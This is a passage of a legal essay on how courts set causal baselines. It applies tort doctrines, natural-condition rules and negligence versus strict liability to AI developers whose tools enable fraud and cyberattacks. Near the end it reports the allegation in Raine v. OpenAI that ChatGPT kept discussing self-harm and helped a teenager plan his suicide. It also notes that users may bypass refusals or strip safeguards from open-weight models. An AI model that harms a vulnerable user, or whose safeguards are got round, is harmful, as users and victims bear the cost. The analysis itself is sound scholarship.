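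The tools' share could be even larger with the same totals. If they had caused 131 frauds and prevented 91, they would have caused just over half of the frauds that happened, and each victim's claim would pass the 50% test. The attributable fraction is therefore the minimum share that the tools caused. If a sound study finds a relative risk above 2, causation is more likely than not, but a relative risk below 2 does not rule that out.

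Timing creates a similar problem. If a poison makes everyone who takes it die ten years early, a study that continues until everyone has died will show no excess deaths among the exposed, although the poison harmed all of them.

Because plaintiffs have the burden of proof, a court can treat 15% as the best figure available unless they produce evidence of prevented frauds. That may justify a judgment for the firms, but the probability of causation could still be higher than 15%, and a legislature that relied on the figure could underestimate how many people the tools had harmed.

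### What each remedy would pay

Courts have several ways to handle claims that depend on statistics, though most developed in cases about disease, and a court might not extend them to fraud. To compare them, suppose that each of the 260 frauds cost a different victim $10,000 and that the tools prevented no frauds. Suppose also that releasing either tool was wrongful and that the victims sue both firms together. The tools then caused $400,000 of the $2.6 million in losses, but nobody knows which 40 victims would not have been defrauded without them.

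| Remedy | What a victim has to show | Payment per victim | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled-risk rule | The tools more than doubled the risk | $0 | $0 |
| Loss of chance | The tools took away a chance of escaping the fraud | $1,538 | $400,000 |
| Material increase in risk, with damages in proportion | The tools added more than a trivial risk | $1,538 | $400,000 |
| Material increase in risk, with full damages | The tools added more than a trivial risk | $10,000 | $2.6 million |
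| Market-share liability | One of the tools caused the fraud, whichever firm made it | $0 | $0 |

### The doubled-risk rule

The figures in *Sienkiewicz* are almost the same as in the fraud example. Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory in Cheshire where her employer, Greif, wrongfully exposed its staff to asbestos, though her exposure was very light. She died of mesothelioma in 2006, aged 74. The trial judge found that asbestos in the general atmosphere gave everyone a risk of 24 cases per million, and that the factory had raised hers to 28.39. That is a relative risk of 1.18 and an attributable fraction of 15%. Because the risk had not doubled, he dismissed her daughter's claim.

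One objection to the doubled-risk rule is that its cutoff is arbitrary. In an earlier case about dermatitis, Lord Salmon imagined an employer whose negligence raised a worker's risk from 52% to 90%. He said this employer would escape liability because the worker would probably have fallen ill anyway, yet an employer who raised the risk from 48% to 60% would have to pay. His arithmetic applies to workers who might still stay healthy. Among workers who have already fallen ill, negligence caused 38 of every 90 cases in his first example and 12 of every 60 in his second. Both fractions are below half, so neither employer would pay under the doubled-risk rule.

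Lord Salmon's complaint is still fair with other numbers. If there were 439 frauds, the firms would pay nothing although their tools had caused 219, and if there were 441, they would pay all 441 victims although their tools had caused 221. Lord Phillips replied that proof on the balance of probabilities can always produce capricious results. That reasonably defends the rule across unrelated lawsuits, where mistakes in favor of defendants may roughly offset mistakes against them, but a firm whose product always adds 15% to an existing risk would win every case.

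Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a court has to decide what happened to one person. Lady Hale, another judge in *Sienkiewicz*, gave the example of a town with twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones. This makes a collision with a blue taxi more likely, but it does not prove that a blue taxi hit a particular pedestrian. The yellow taxis might have worse drivers. Lord Rodger wanted some evidence about the individual as well, such as a patient developing a condition immediately after taking a drug.

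Judges regularly rely on their own sense of what is probable, and Lady Hale thought well-researched statistics were at least as valuable as a judge's hunches. The Texas Supreme Court has likewise accepted studies showing a more than doubled risk as part of the evidence of causation, without treating that result as automatically sufficient.

The UK Supreme Court refused to apply the doubled-risk rule to mesothelioma, and Costello's daughter won under a different rule. Lord Phillips would have allowed the doubled-risk rule for some other diseases if the data were sound, but he warned that a relative risk only just above 2 was weak evidence. Uncertainty in the baseline makes that evidence weaker. If the estimate of 220 frauds could be wrong by 20 in either direction, the threshold of twice the baseline could be anywhere from 400 to 480.

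### Loss of chance

In *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and the hospital negligently failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Even with prompt treatment, there was a 75% chance that the hip would have been permanently disabled, so the trial judge awarded 25% of full damages. The equivalent award for a fraud victim is about 15% of $10,000, or $1,538.

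The House of Lords overturned the award. It reasoned that when the boy reached the hospital, either enough blood vessels had survived to save the hip or they had not. The 25% reflected only the doctors' uncertainty about which was true. Too few vessels had probably survived, so the boy had no chance of recovery left to lose, and the hospital owed him nothing for the disability.

However, lawyers could say the same about almost any past event. And under the all-or-nothing approach, if 100 patients like Hotson suffered the same delay, the hospital would pay them nothing, even though about 25 would be disabled because of it. Paying each of the 100 a quarter of full damages would make the hospital pay for the harm it did, but most of the money would go to patients the delay did not harm. In the fraud example, the 220 victims whom swindlers would have defrauded anyway each receive $1,538 that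 the firms do not owe them, while the other 40 each receive $8,462 too little. Loss of chance is therefore better at making firms pay for the risk they create than at compensating the people they harm.

A court that adopts the remedy also has to decide how much to award when the probability of causation is above 50%. If it awards a fraction of the damages below 50% and full damages above it, defendants as a group pay for more harm than they caused. To avoid this, the court would have to award only 80% of the damages to a victim whose probability of causation is 80%.

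Some American courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 1962 case about a sailor who fell overboard. Nobody noticed until more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. The court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

### Material increase in risk

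The rule that decided Costello's case comes from a 1972 House of Lords decision about a brick worker named McGhee. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in dust and sweat, and he developed dermatitis. The employer had breached its duty only by failing to provide showers, so the baseline was the same job with showers. The House of Lords held the employer liable even though doctors could say only that washing would have reduced the risk, not that it would have prevented his illness.

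In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords extended this approach to workers with mesothelioma whom several employers had wrongfully exposed to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose dust had caused the cancer. If four employers had each supplied a quarter of the dust, the probability that any one of them had caused the disease would be 25%, and under the ordinary test all four would escape liability even though they had caused it between them. Lord Bingham thought it less unjust to make a negligent employer pay for a disease it might not have caused than to leave the victim with nothing. The claimant therefore had to show only that the employer had materially increased the risk, which in practice means by more than a trivial amount.

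Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus*, the judges limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Mesothelioma typically appears at least 30 years after exposure, and if an employer had gone out of business by then, the victim lost that employer's share. Within months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma only, making each responsible employer liable for the full damages. Greif therefore had to pay in full for a cancer that its dust had about a 15% chance of causing.

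Lady Hale accepted that the law now imposed full responsibility on a defendant who probably had not caused the disease, and thought that only undoing *Fairchild* would answer that objection. Lord Bingham's argument was strong on the facts before him, where every employer was at fault and at least one had to be responsible. It is much weaker for Costello, because most of her risk came from the general atmosphere. In the fraud example, the same approach would charge the firms $2.6 million for $400,000 of harm. Proportional liability, as in *Barker*, gives the right total.

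Discussing *Barker*, Lord Phillips asked why a court that can measure each employer's share of the risk well enough to divide the damages can't use those shares to decide who probably caused the disease. He answered that too little was known about mesothelioma. Scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fiber triggers the cancer, and earlier and later exposures might work together. He accepted the same data for dividing damages between wrongdoers because there was nothing better. An error in the division moves some money from one employer to another but doesn't defeat the whole claim, as an error about causation can.

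The rule applies only when the competing causes work in the same way, as Lord Hoffmann explained in *Barker*. This would exclude a lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking might have caused. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after doctors negligently gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions he had suffered could also have caused the blindness, and he could not rely on the *McGhee* approach. A court applying the rule to fraud would have to decide whether a letter from a swindler and a letter from an AI tool work in the same way. They probably do if both deceive the reader with the same false story, but a cloned voice is harder to match with any older fraud.

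### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not find out which one had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

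A company can object that it is paying women who never took its pills, but the payments roughly balance over many cases. A company that made 10% of the pills probably caused about 10% of the injuries, so paying a tenth of the damages in every case costs it about as much as paying all the damages in a tenth of the cases.

This remedy is for victims who know which product harmed them but not who made it. The fraud victims do not know whether an AI tool was involved, so they cannot use market shares to separate the 40 extra frauds from the other 220. If they could identify those 40, two firms with equal sales would each pay $200,000.

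Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, reports that courts have been reluctant to use market-share liability beyond DES, partly because they ask whether the products are interchangeable. Lior argues that the doctrine suits AI, since a few large companies dominate the industry and their algorithms are similar. But market share is a good measure of harm only if each sale is about equally dangerous, and safeguards can make one firm's sales less dangerous than another's. With firm B's tool already out, firm A's tool added 10 frauds without safeguards and would have added 3 with them. If firm A sold the same number of copies either way, its market share, and so its fraction of the damages, would be the same. Safeguards would reduce the total damages, but firm A would get only part of that saving, and firm B, which had taken no extra care, would get the rest.

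## Natural growth and other dangers nobody made

A court divides harm between an old risk and a new one only if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Under traditional common law, which judges develop case by case, landholders owed people outside their land no such duty for dangers that arose naturally on it. If an oak that nobody had planted rotted and fell through a neighbor's roof, the landholder did not have to pay. A company might want a similar rule for the dangers of technical progress that it believes would have happened anyway.

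### The rule and its definition

In the Supreme Court of California's *Sprecher v. Adamson Companies* (1981), Chief Justice Bird described the old immunity as absolute, applying no matter how great the danger to the neighbor or how easily it could have been removed. *Trains, Trucks, Trees and Shrubs* (Jones, 1994) describes a case in which a train killed a driver at a crossing where uncut bushes hid its approach. A New York court found that the landowner had no common-law duty to road users to control the bushes.

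Under section 363 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a possessor of land is not liable for physical harm that a natural condition of the land causes to people outside it. Comment b defines a natural condition as one that no human act has changed, whether by the present possessor, a previous possessor or a stranger. Trees, weeds and other plants that grow naturally are included if they grow on land "not artificially made receptive to them". Buildings, excavations and plants that someone has planted or preserved are artificial, even if they become dangerous only because natural forces later act on them.

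Section 840, published in 1979, applies the same distinction to nuisance, the tort of interfering unreasonably with a neighbor's use of land. A possessor of land is not liable for a nuisance that results solely from a natural condition. A comment on the section excludes from "natural condition" any condition that "would not have arisen but for the effect of human activity". Both sections make exceptions to protect people on public highways, so the owner of a city lot must take reasonable care to keep its trees from falling on passing cars.

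### Why owners were exempt

One reason for the rule was fairness. A New Jersey court thought it unfair to make owners pay for hazards they had done nothing to create, just because they lived there. Another reason was the common law's distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Strangers generally have no legal duty to rescue each other, and defenders of the rule argued that an owner who ignores a rotting wild tree has merely failed to help. Some courts also worried about the cost of inspecting every tree on a large forest tract.

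These reasons are strong when the owner knows nothing of the danger or could do little about it, but much weaker when the owner knows that a tree is about to fall on a neighbor's house and could easily have it cut down.

### Four approaches to encroaching trees

Most disputes involve roots and branches that cross a boundary. In *Michalson v. Nutting* (1931), the roots of a poplar clogged a neighbor's sewer pipes. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the neighbor could cut the roots but could not sue, because allowing such claims would invite countless lawsuits, many of them vexatious.

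In *Sterling v. Weinstein* (1950), Judge Hood of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals preferred this approach to the Restatement's. He saw little sense in holding an owner liable for an attractive tree that someone had planted but not for a scrubby one that had seeded itself. He also suspected that courts would often be unable to tell whether a tree had been planted.

Cutting back vegetation does not always solve the problem. In *Melnick v. CSX Corp* (1986), heard by the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland, vegetation from a railroad's land kept blocking the roof drains of a Baltimore building. The building's owner, Jonathan Melnick, spent $1,000 cutting down several trees, but they grew back. The judges found Hawaii's alternative "somewhat tantalizing" but still chose the Massachusetts rule for its simplicity and certainty.

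Hawaii's rule comes from *Whitesell v. Houlton* (1981). A tree's owner must pay if its branches or roots cause real harm to a neighbor's property, and must cut them back if such harm is imminent. Shade, falling leaves and damage to other plants do not count as harm under the rule.

From 1939, Virginia's courts allowed a claim only if the plant was "noxious" and its roots had done significant damage. Judges elsewhere were unsure whether "noxious" meant poisonous or merely harmful. In 2007, in a case about a sweet gum tree allegedly damaging a townhouse, Virginia's highest court dropped the "noxious" requirement and adopted Hawaii's approach for neighboring residential lots. It thought the same duty would be unreasonable for owners of farmland or old forest.

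| Approach | Roots of a self-sown tree crack a neighbor's wall | Roots of a planted tree crack it |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | The neighbor may cut the roots but gets no damages | The same |
| Restatement (Second) | No damages | The owner can be liable |
| Virginia, 1939 to 2007 | Damages only if the tree is noxious | The same |
| Hawaii, and Virginia's residential lots since 2007 | The owner is liable | The same |

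The origin of the tree affects the result only under the Restatement.

### Planted, pruned and cleared

Planted trees are an easy case under the Restatement. They count as artificial because someone planted them, even though their growth is natural. In one illustration, someone buys land that already has a row of eucalyptus trees near the boundary, and the roots damage the neighbor's property. The buyer can be liable without having planted the trees.

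A tree that seeds itself and is then pruned is harder to classify. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Edward J. Scannavino v. Marie Walsh* (2016), a mulberry tree and some shrubs had sprung up beside a cinder-block retaining wall after Marie and Everett Walsh bought their house in 2004. Marie Walsh or her son trimmed them every year but never touched the roots. Scannavino, who owned the neighboring property, claimed the roots had tilted the wall and sought $12,750.

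He argued that years of maintenance had made the trees artificial. Judge Leone disagreed, because "preserving" a tree means doing something to keep it alive or growing, and the Walshes had only cut theirs back. Nothing suggested that the trimming had made the roots grow faster. If trimming alone created liability, an owner who pruned would be worse off than one who neglected the land. The court did not decide whether an owner would be liable if pruning had made a tree healthier.

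The court was therefore asking what the Walshes had added to the growth of the roots. That is a but-for question, although the court asked it only to decide whether the trees were natural.

Weeds on cleared land are even harder to classify. In *Giles v. Walker* (1890), an English case that American judges still cite for the old rule, thistles sprang up on former forest land after someone cultivated it, and large quantities of their seeds blew onto a neighbor's land. The court held that the occupier had no duty to cut the thistles. Under the Restatement, the thistles would probably be artificial, because they would not have grown there if cultivation had not made the land receptive to them.

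Taken literally, however, the Restatement's but-for wording would make most farm weeds artificial, since someone once cleared most fields. It also gives a court no way to allow for weeds that would have grown anyway. To allow for those weeds, a court could compare the field with the same land uncleared and hold the farmer responsible only for the additional weeds.

### Judges abandon the exemption

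On February 25, 1961, lightning set fire to a 100-foot redgum tree on Allan Goldman's land in Western Australia. According to the headnote of the Privy Council's *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), he cleared the ground around it, sprayed the area with water and had the tree cut down the next day. He could then have put the fire out with water, but he decided to let it burn out. On March 1 the wind rose, the temperature reached 105°F, and the fire revived and spread to his neighbors' properties.

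The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held Goldman liable. An occupier has to take reasonable steps against a hazard, whether natural or man-made, if they know of it, can foresee the consequences of leaving it and are able to deal with it. Because the occupier did not seek the danger, the standard depends on their means. An elderly owner of a small plot has to do less than a wealthy company. Nearly Legal's *Measuring a measured duty* (2010) calls this limited obligation a "measured duty".

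A railway that carelessly started a fire could argue that it was not liable if the fire merged with one started by lightning. Goldman had no such argument because he was sued for failing to put out a fire that lightning had started.

The English Court of Appeal followed *Goldman* in *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979). The National Trust, a conservation charity, owned Burrow Mump, a natural mound in Somerset with houses below it. e-lawresources' *Leakey & Ors v National Trust* recounts that the charity had known since 1968 that soil might fall, but that its lawyers advised it would not be liable for natural slides. After the hot summer and wet autumn of 1976, Mrs. Leakey saw a large crack open above her house and offered to pay half the cost of making the bank safe. The charity refused, and a few weeks later the bank gave way. The court held that the charity had owed its neighbors a duty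 to do what was reasonable. The lawyers' advice had fairly described the old rule, and the case shows how that rule could encourage an owner to ignore a cheap precaution.

California went further in *Sprecher*. Heavy rain in March 1978 set off an ancient landslide in Malibu. Part of the slide lay on a 90-acre parcel owned by a group of developers, who had done nothing to cause or worsen it. Peter Sprecher's house rotated and pressed against the house next door. His neighbor sued him, and he sued the developers.

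The Supreme Court of California abolished the distinction between natural and artificial conditions. Bird reasoned that possession gives an owner control over the land, and that this control is enough to create a duty. Owners already had to deal with dangerous structures built by a previous owner or a stranger, so the old exemption for natural conditions could not rest on the idea that people answer only for dangers they create. The exemption also led to absurd results. If a dead branch struck both a trespasser on the owner's land and a neighbor just across the boundary, only the trespasser could sue.

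Justice Richardson agreed but could not imagine what the developers could reasonably have done about a slide so large, deep and old. His doubt shows that abolishing the exemption does not make owners pay for every natural disaster. A court now has to examine the precautions, but an owner was not careless if no reasonable precaution would have worked.

The American Law Institute has since adopted a compromise in section 54 of the Third Restatement. Possessors of commercial land owe reasonable care for natural conditions, while other possessors owe it only if they know of the risk or the risk is obvious. The New Jersey court declined to apply section 54 in *Scannavino* because the state's highest court still followed the older Restatement.

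### The knotweed in Bridgend

Even where an owner has a duty, a victim has to show that the breach made a difference. Marc Davies bought a terraced house in South Wales in 2004. Bridgend County Borough Council owned the embankment behind his garden, where Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, was growing. White (2024), who was the council's barrister, reports in *Untying the knot* that a resident had probably dumped the plant over a garden wall. The knotweed's underground stems had spread into Davies's plot well before he bought the house.

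This spread was not yet a legal wrong. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), the council breached its duty from 2013, when public information should have alerted it to the risk, until 2018, when it began an effective treatment program.

Davies at first claimed about £34,000. By the time of the appeals, the parties were disputing £4,900, the amount by which the house would be worth less even after treatment because buyers are wary of land that has had knotweed. Davies had already given up the claim for the treatment itself, which an expert estimated would cost £1,800, because the land had needed treating before the breach began.

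The trial judge refused to award the £4,900, reasoning that nuisance law does not protect purely economic interests. The Court of Appeal disagreed and awarded it. The judges thought it did not matter that the knotweed had arrived long before the council's breach, because the plant was still on Davies's land during the breach. They relied on *Delaware Mansions*, in which new owners of a building recovered more than £500,000 for strengthening its foundations, although a neighbor's tree roots had damaged the building before they bought it.

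The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in May 2024. Lord Stephens concluded that the house would have lost the £4,900 in value even without the council's breach between 2013 and 2018, because the knotweed was already there and nobody had shown that the breach increased the loss. *Delaware Mansions* allowed owners to recover the reasonable cost of ending a continuing nuisance, not a fall in market value that came before the breach. *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (Wiss-Carline, 2026) reports that Lord Burrows compared the case with one in which a careless driver did not have to pay for respraying a Rolls-Royce because it already needed a respray before the collision.

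Davies's fallback argument was better. He said that buyers' wariness fades with time, so the house would have recovered some of its value by 2018 if the council had begun treatment in 2013. He argued that the council should therefore pay the difference, or the full £4,900 if it could not show what the difference was. The court rejected this because he had not included it in his written case, had no evidence for it and had the burden of proving the amount.

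But his reasoning about the baseline was sound. The right comparison is between the house as it was in 2018 and as it would have been that year after five years of treatment. A loss that began before 2013 could still have been smaller by 2018 with proper treatment. The early start of the loss defeated the claim only because nobody had proved that treatment would have reduced the loss. White accepts that a future claimant could in theory recover any extra treatment cost or loss of value that arose during the breach, but expects this to be difficult to prove.

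### An exemption is not a baseline

The council won because Davies could not prove that its breach had added to the harm, not because knotweed is natural. Under the Restatement's definition, a plant that a resident had dumped on the embankment without the council's consent would still be artificial.

A baseline requires measuring the harm, because the defendant has a duty but is liable only for what it added. An exemption ends the case before that measurement, though the result can be the same. In the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Matthew W. Cline v. Dunlora South, LLC* (2012), a dead or dying tree fell on Cline's car and fractured his spine. The tree had stood about 16 feet from a road that carried 25,000 vehicles a day, and Cline alleged that it had been visibly decaying for years. The majority held that landowners beside a road must not make it more dangerous "than in a state of nature",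 or than the road authority had left it. Cline had not alleged that Dunlora had done so, and he lost, over three dissents.

That duty sets a baseline. If Dunlora had dug through the tree's roots and weakened it, the company would have made the road more dangerous and could have been liable. Under the Restatement, a court would have to decide whether the tree was still a natural condition after the digging. If it was not, the exemption would not apply, but the court would still need a baseline to work out how much of the danger came from the digging and how much from rot.

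The fraud figures show how much the rules can differ. Suppose a court treated fraud as a natural hazard on firm A's land, and firm B's tool was already available.

| Rule | Frauds for which firm A could be responsible |
|---|---|
| Exemption covering all fraud | None of the 260 |
| Baseline with firm B's tool alone | The 10 that firm A's release added |
| Measured duty, as in *Goldman* | The 10, and any others that it knew were likely and could reasonably have prevented |

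The last row depends on control. Goldman could put out a fire on his own land. Firm A has no comparable control over a swindler who uses the telephone, though it has more control over what people do with its own tool.

### From natural growth to technical progress

The exemption depended on where a danger came from, not on whether it was inevitable. It therefore would not support an argument that AI capabilities grow much as weeds do, and that a developer should not be liable for dangers that were coming anyway. An abandoned building will eventually collapse if nobody repairs it, but it is an artificial condition from the day someone builds it. A planted eucalyptus will send out roots without further help, but the law attributes the damage they cause to the planting.

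Technical progress consists of human acts, such as engineers designing models and companies deciding to train and release them. A rival's work is human conduct too, and the Restatement expressly treated a condition as artificial if a third person had created it, even without the owner's consent. A developer who says that rivals would have released the same thing is therefore making a claim about causation, and needs a baseline and evidence of what the rivals would have done.

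The old rule was meant to be fair, and that reason does apply to the 20 extra frauds that would have happened this year without either tool, since firm A did nothing to cause them. But swindlers caused them, so they are no more natural than the tools. Under the but-for test, these frauds are already not attributed to firm A, so it needs no exemption.

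## Proving what an AI developer's conduct added

If firm A argues that rivals would have released the same tool anyway, it needs evidence of what would have happened if it had not released its own. A victim who sues firm A for carelessness needs evidence of what would have happened if the firm had taken more care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks that in many cases the mere use of an AI system will be enough to prove factual causation. For example, if a fully autonomous car hits a highway barrier, few people will doubt that autonomous driving caused the crash. Causation is harder to prove when the developer replies that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury.

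### The careful release as a legal baseline

That reply can succeed because the baseline in negligence law is a world in which the developer took reasonable care, not a world without the model. For the speeding driver, the baseline is the same trip at a lawful speed. The careless part of the conduct must have caused the injury, a requirement some scholars call "tortious-aspect causation."

In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The plaintiff had to prove that the overdose, and not merely the drug, caused the disease, because a doctor could properly have prescribed a lower dose.

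In the fraud example, if firm A's only carelessness was leaving out safeguards, a negligence claim covers 7 frauds rather than the 40 that the two tools together added. The example also sets aside the fact that American negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to make an exception when a model behaves much like a human fraudster.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a model without checking how people might misuse it. A criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have succeeded without the model, or with a model that had reasonable safeguards. In a real case, the victims would have to prove the point about safeguards. Proof that the criminal needed the model would not be enough.

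### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this requirement will defeat many deserving claims. Suppose a model gives advice that injures someone, and the developer carelessly failed to test the model enough. According to Ramakrishnan's account of Weil's argument, the plaintiff must also prove that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards that would have prevented the injury. This may be very hard to prove because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings.

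Proof is difficult partly because a test prevents an injury only if it reveals the fault, the developer acts on the result, and the change is enough to stop that injury. If a court thought each step was 70% likely once the earlier ones had happened, all three together would be only about 34% likely, which is too low for an ordinary claim.

Weil therefore favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The victim would no longer have to isolate a careless part of the developer's conduct, so the baseline would be a world in which firm A did not release its tool. Firm A would be liable for 10 frauds instead of 7.

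Weil's best argument rests on the other 3 frauds, which would have happened even with a careful release. Under negligence law, a careful firm pays nothing for them, so it can ignore them when it decides whether to release the tool. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that even the leading companies do not know how to build safe systems. If a company thinks that releasing a system creates a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil wants it to consider waiting six months for better safety tools. If liability depends only on whether the company took the known precautions, the company has little reason to wait.

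Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. In a 1951 House of Lords case, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play it without substantial risk. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If releasing firm A's tool was unreasonable in the same way, the baseline for careful conduct is a world without the release, and negligence law also gives 10.

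Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about a release that was reasonable on the whole but did some harm. Strict liability would make firm A pay for the 3 frauds that a careful release adds, and negligence would not. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is better here because it accounts for benefits to society that the developer does not collect as revenue. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might withhold a worthwhile tool. Weil's argument for strict liability is more persuasive when a tool's benefits go mostly to the firm and its customers while strangers bear the risk.

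Ramakrishnan and Weil also differ over disasters too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets below $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability altogether by choosing the safer release. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for some of the risk while it still has money. Weil acknowledges that current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

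### How courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that courts already ease the burden of proving causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. For example, people injured by a product that lacked a warning can rarely prove they would have followed one. Many judges therefore apply a "heeding presumption", which assumes they would have.

In *Zuchowicz*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. In asbestos litigation, courts radically changed the burden of proof because workers with cancer could almost never have met the but-for test against any one manufacturer. The market-share rule for DES is another such change.

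Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. Ramakrishnan points out that judges can therefore let a case with weak evidence of causation go to the jury if the evidence of carelessness is strong.

Ramakrishnan also cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning that there was none. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer that carelessly failed to keep records of dangerous uses of its model.

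Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives a further reason to favor plaintiffs. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over models that people can interpret, so they are partly responsible for the opacity. Abungu uses this point to argue for relaxing the requirement that harm be foreseeable, especially when courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. The argument applies at least as well to proof of causation, because a developer could otherwise benefit from having built a model that nobody can explain.

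These cases weaken Weil's claim that opacity will defeat negligence suits, but they do not guarantee an accurate result. Suppose records show that swindlers used firm A's tool in 30 of the 260 frauds, and that safeguards would have prevented 7 of those 30. The probability that firm A's carelessness caused any given one of those 30 is then 23%. All 30 victims would lose under the ordinary standard, but all 30 could win under Calabresi's reasoning, and firm A would then pay for more than four times the harm its carelessness caused. Loss-of-chance damages would give the right total by paying each victim 23% of their loss.

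Calabresi's rule does let the defendant answer with its own evidence, and AI developers can sometimes run an experiment that most defendants cannot. If firm A kept the swindlers' requests, it could run them again through a version of the tool with safeguards and count how many that version refuses. The mesothelioma victims' employers could not repeat the exposure with less dust. The count would not show exactly how much fraud the safeguards would have prevented, because a swindler who met a refusal might have reworded the request or gone to firm B.

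### A cyberattack that a model may have enabled

Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which system. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help.

How a developer releases its model affects how much evidence there is of what users did with it. The developer can log use of a model that runs on its own servers, but has no such record when users download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Ramakrishnan observes that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, even when doing so makes misuse more likely.

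Both negligence and strict liability create this incentive, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also counteracts it, because a court may find the riskier form of release careless. Even then, the developer owes nothing unless the victim can also connect the attack to its model. Negligence therefore discourages the riskier release only if courts relax that part of the proof too. They would need to do so cautiously, because if several developers had released suitable models, presuming that a particular one supplied the attacker could make the wrong company pay.

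Even if investigators find the model on the attacker's computer, the victims still have to show that the attacker could not have done the same damage with other tools. They must also show what a careful release would have changed. If the model was open-weight and the attacker could have removed any safeguards within hours, adding safeguards might have prevented nothing. The victims would do better to argue that a careful developer would have kept the model on its own servers or not released it at all. The developer would reply that open release was reasonable, so the choice of baseline depends on what reasonable care required.

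### How well an AI agent should behave

Ramakrishnan uses the phrase "baseline problem" for the question of how a court should judge whether an AI agent's own conduct was careless, which is separate from causation. The question arises because some lawyers would make developers liable for their AI agents in much the way that employers are liable for careless employees, even if the employer was careful. One proposal is to compare the agent's error rate with that of competent people doing the same work.

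Ramakrishnan objects that this comparison can become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use the same AI model to diagnose a disease, the model's error rate will match theirs, and it can never count as careless. A general-purpose agent may have no suitable comparison group. For example, an AI assistant that runs every device in a house might cause a fire, but no human profession does the same job.

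Even where error rates are a good test of conduct, they would not replace a causal baseline. Suppose careful doctors miss a tumor in 6% of scans and a model misses one in 4%. The model passes the test, but a particular patient may still have suffered because it missed a tumor that a doctor would have found. If the figures were reversed, the model would fail the test, but a doctor might have missed that patient's tumor too.

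### Raine v. OpenAI

In lawsuits over suicides, families often know which chatbot the person used and have a record of the conversations, but they cannot observe what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sue OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn, under both negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI's guidelines once told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that the company changed them in May 2024 so that ChatGPT would keep talking. This allegation gives the court a specific baseline, the same product under the earlier rule.

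OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also described a history of depression and a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse. The company also blamed his misuse of the product, citing terms that forbid users to bypass its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

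An earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. The careful baseline changes only the product and leaves everything about Raine the same, including his depression. The family's negligence claim fails if he would have died at the same time anyway, but if a more careful chatbot would probably have kept him alive, OpenAI's carelessness was a cause of his death along with his illness. The illness could also make safeguards more important, since they exist largely for users in his condition. The illness might still reduce the damages if it would have shortened his life or limited his future earnings, as the boy's fall did in *Dillon*.

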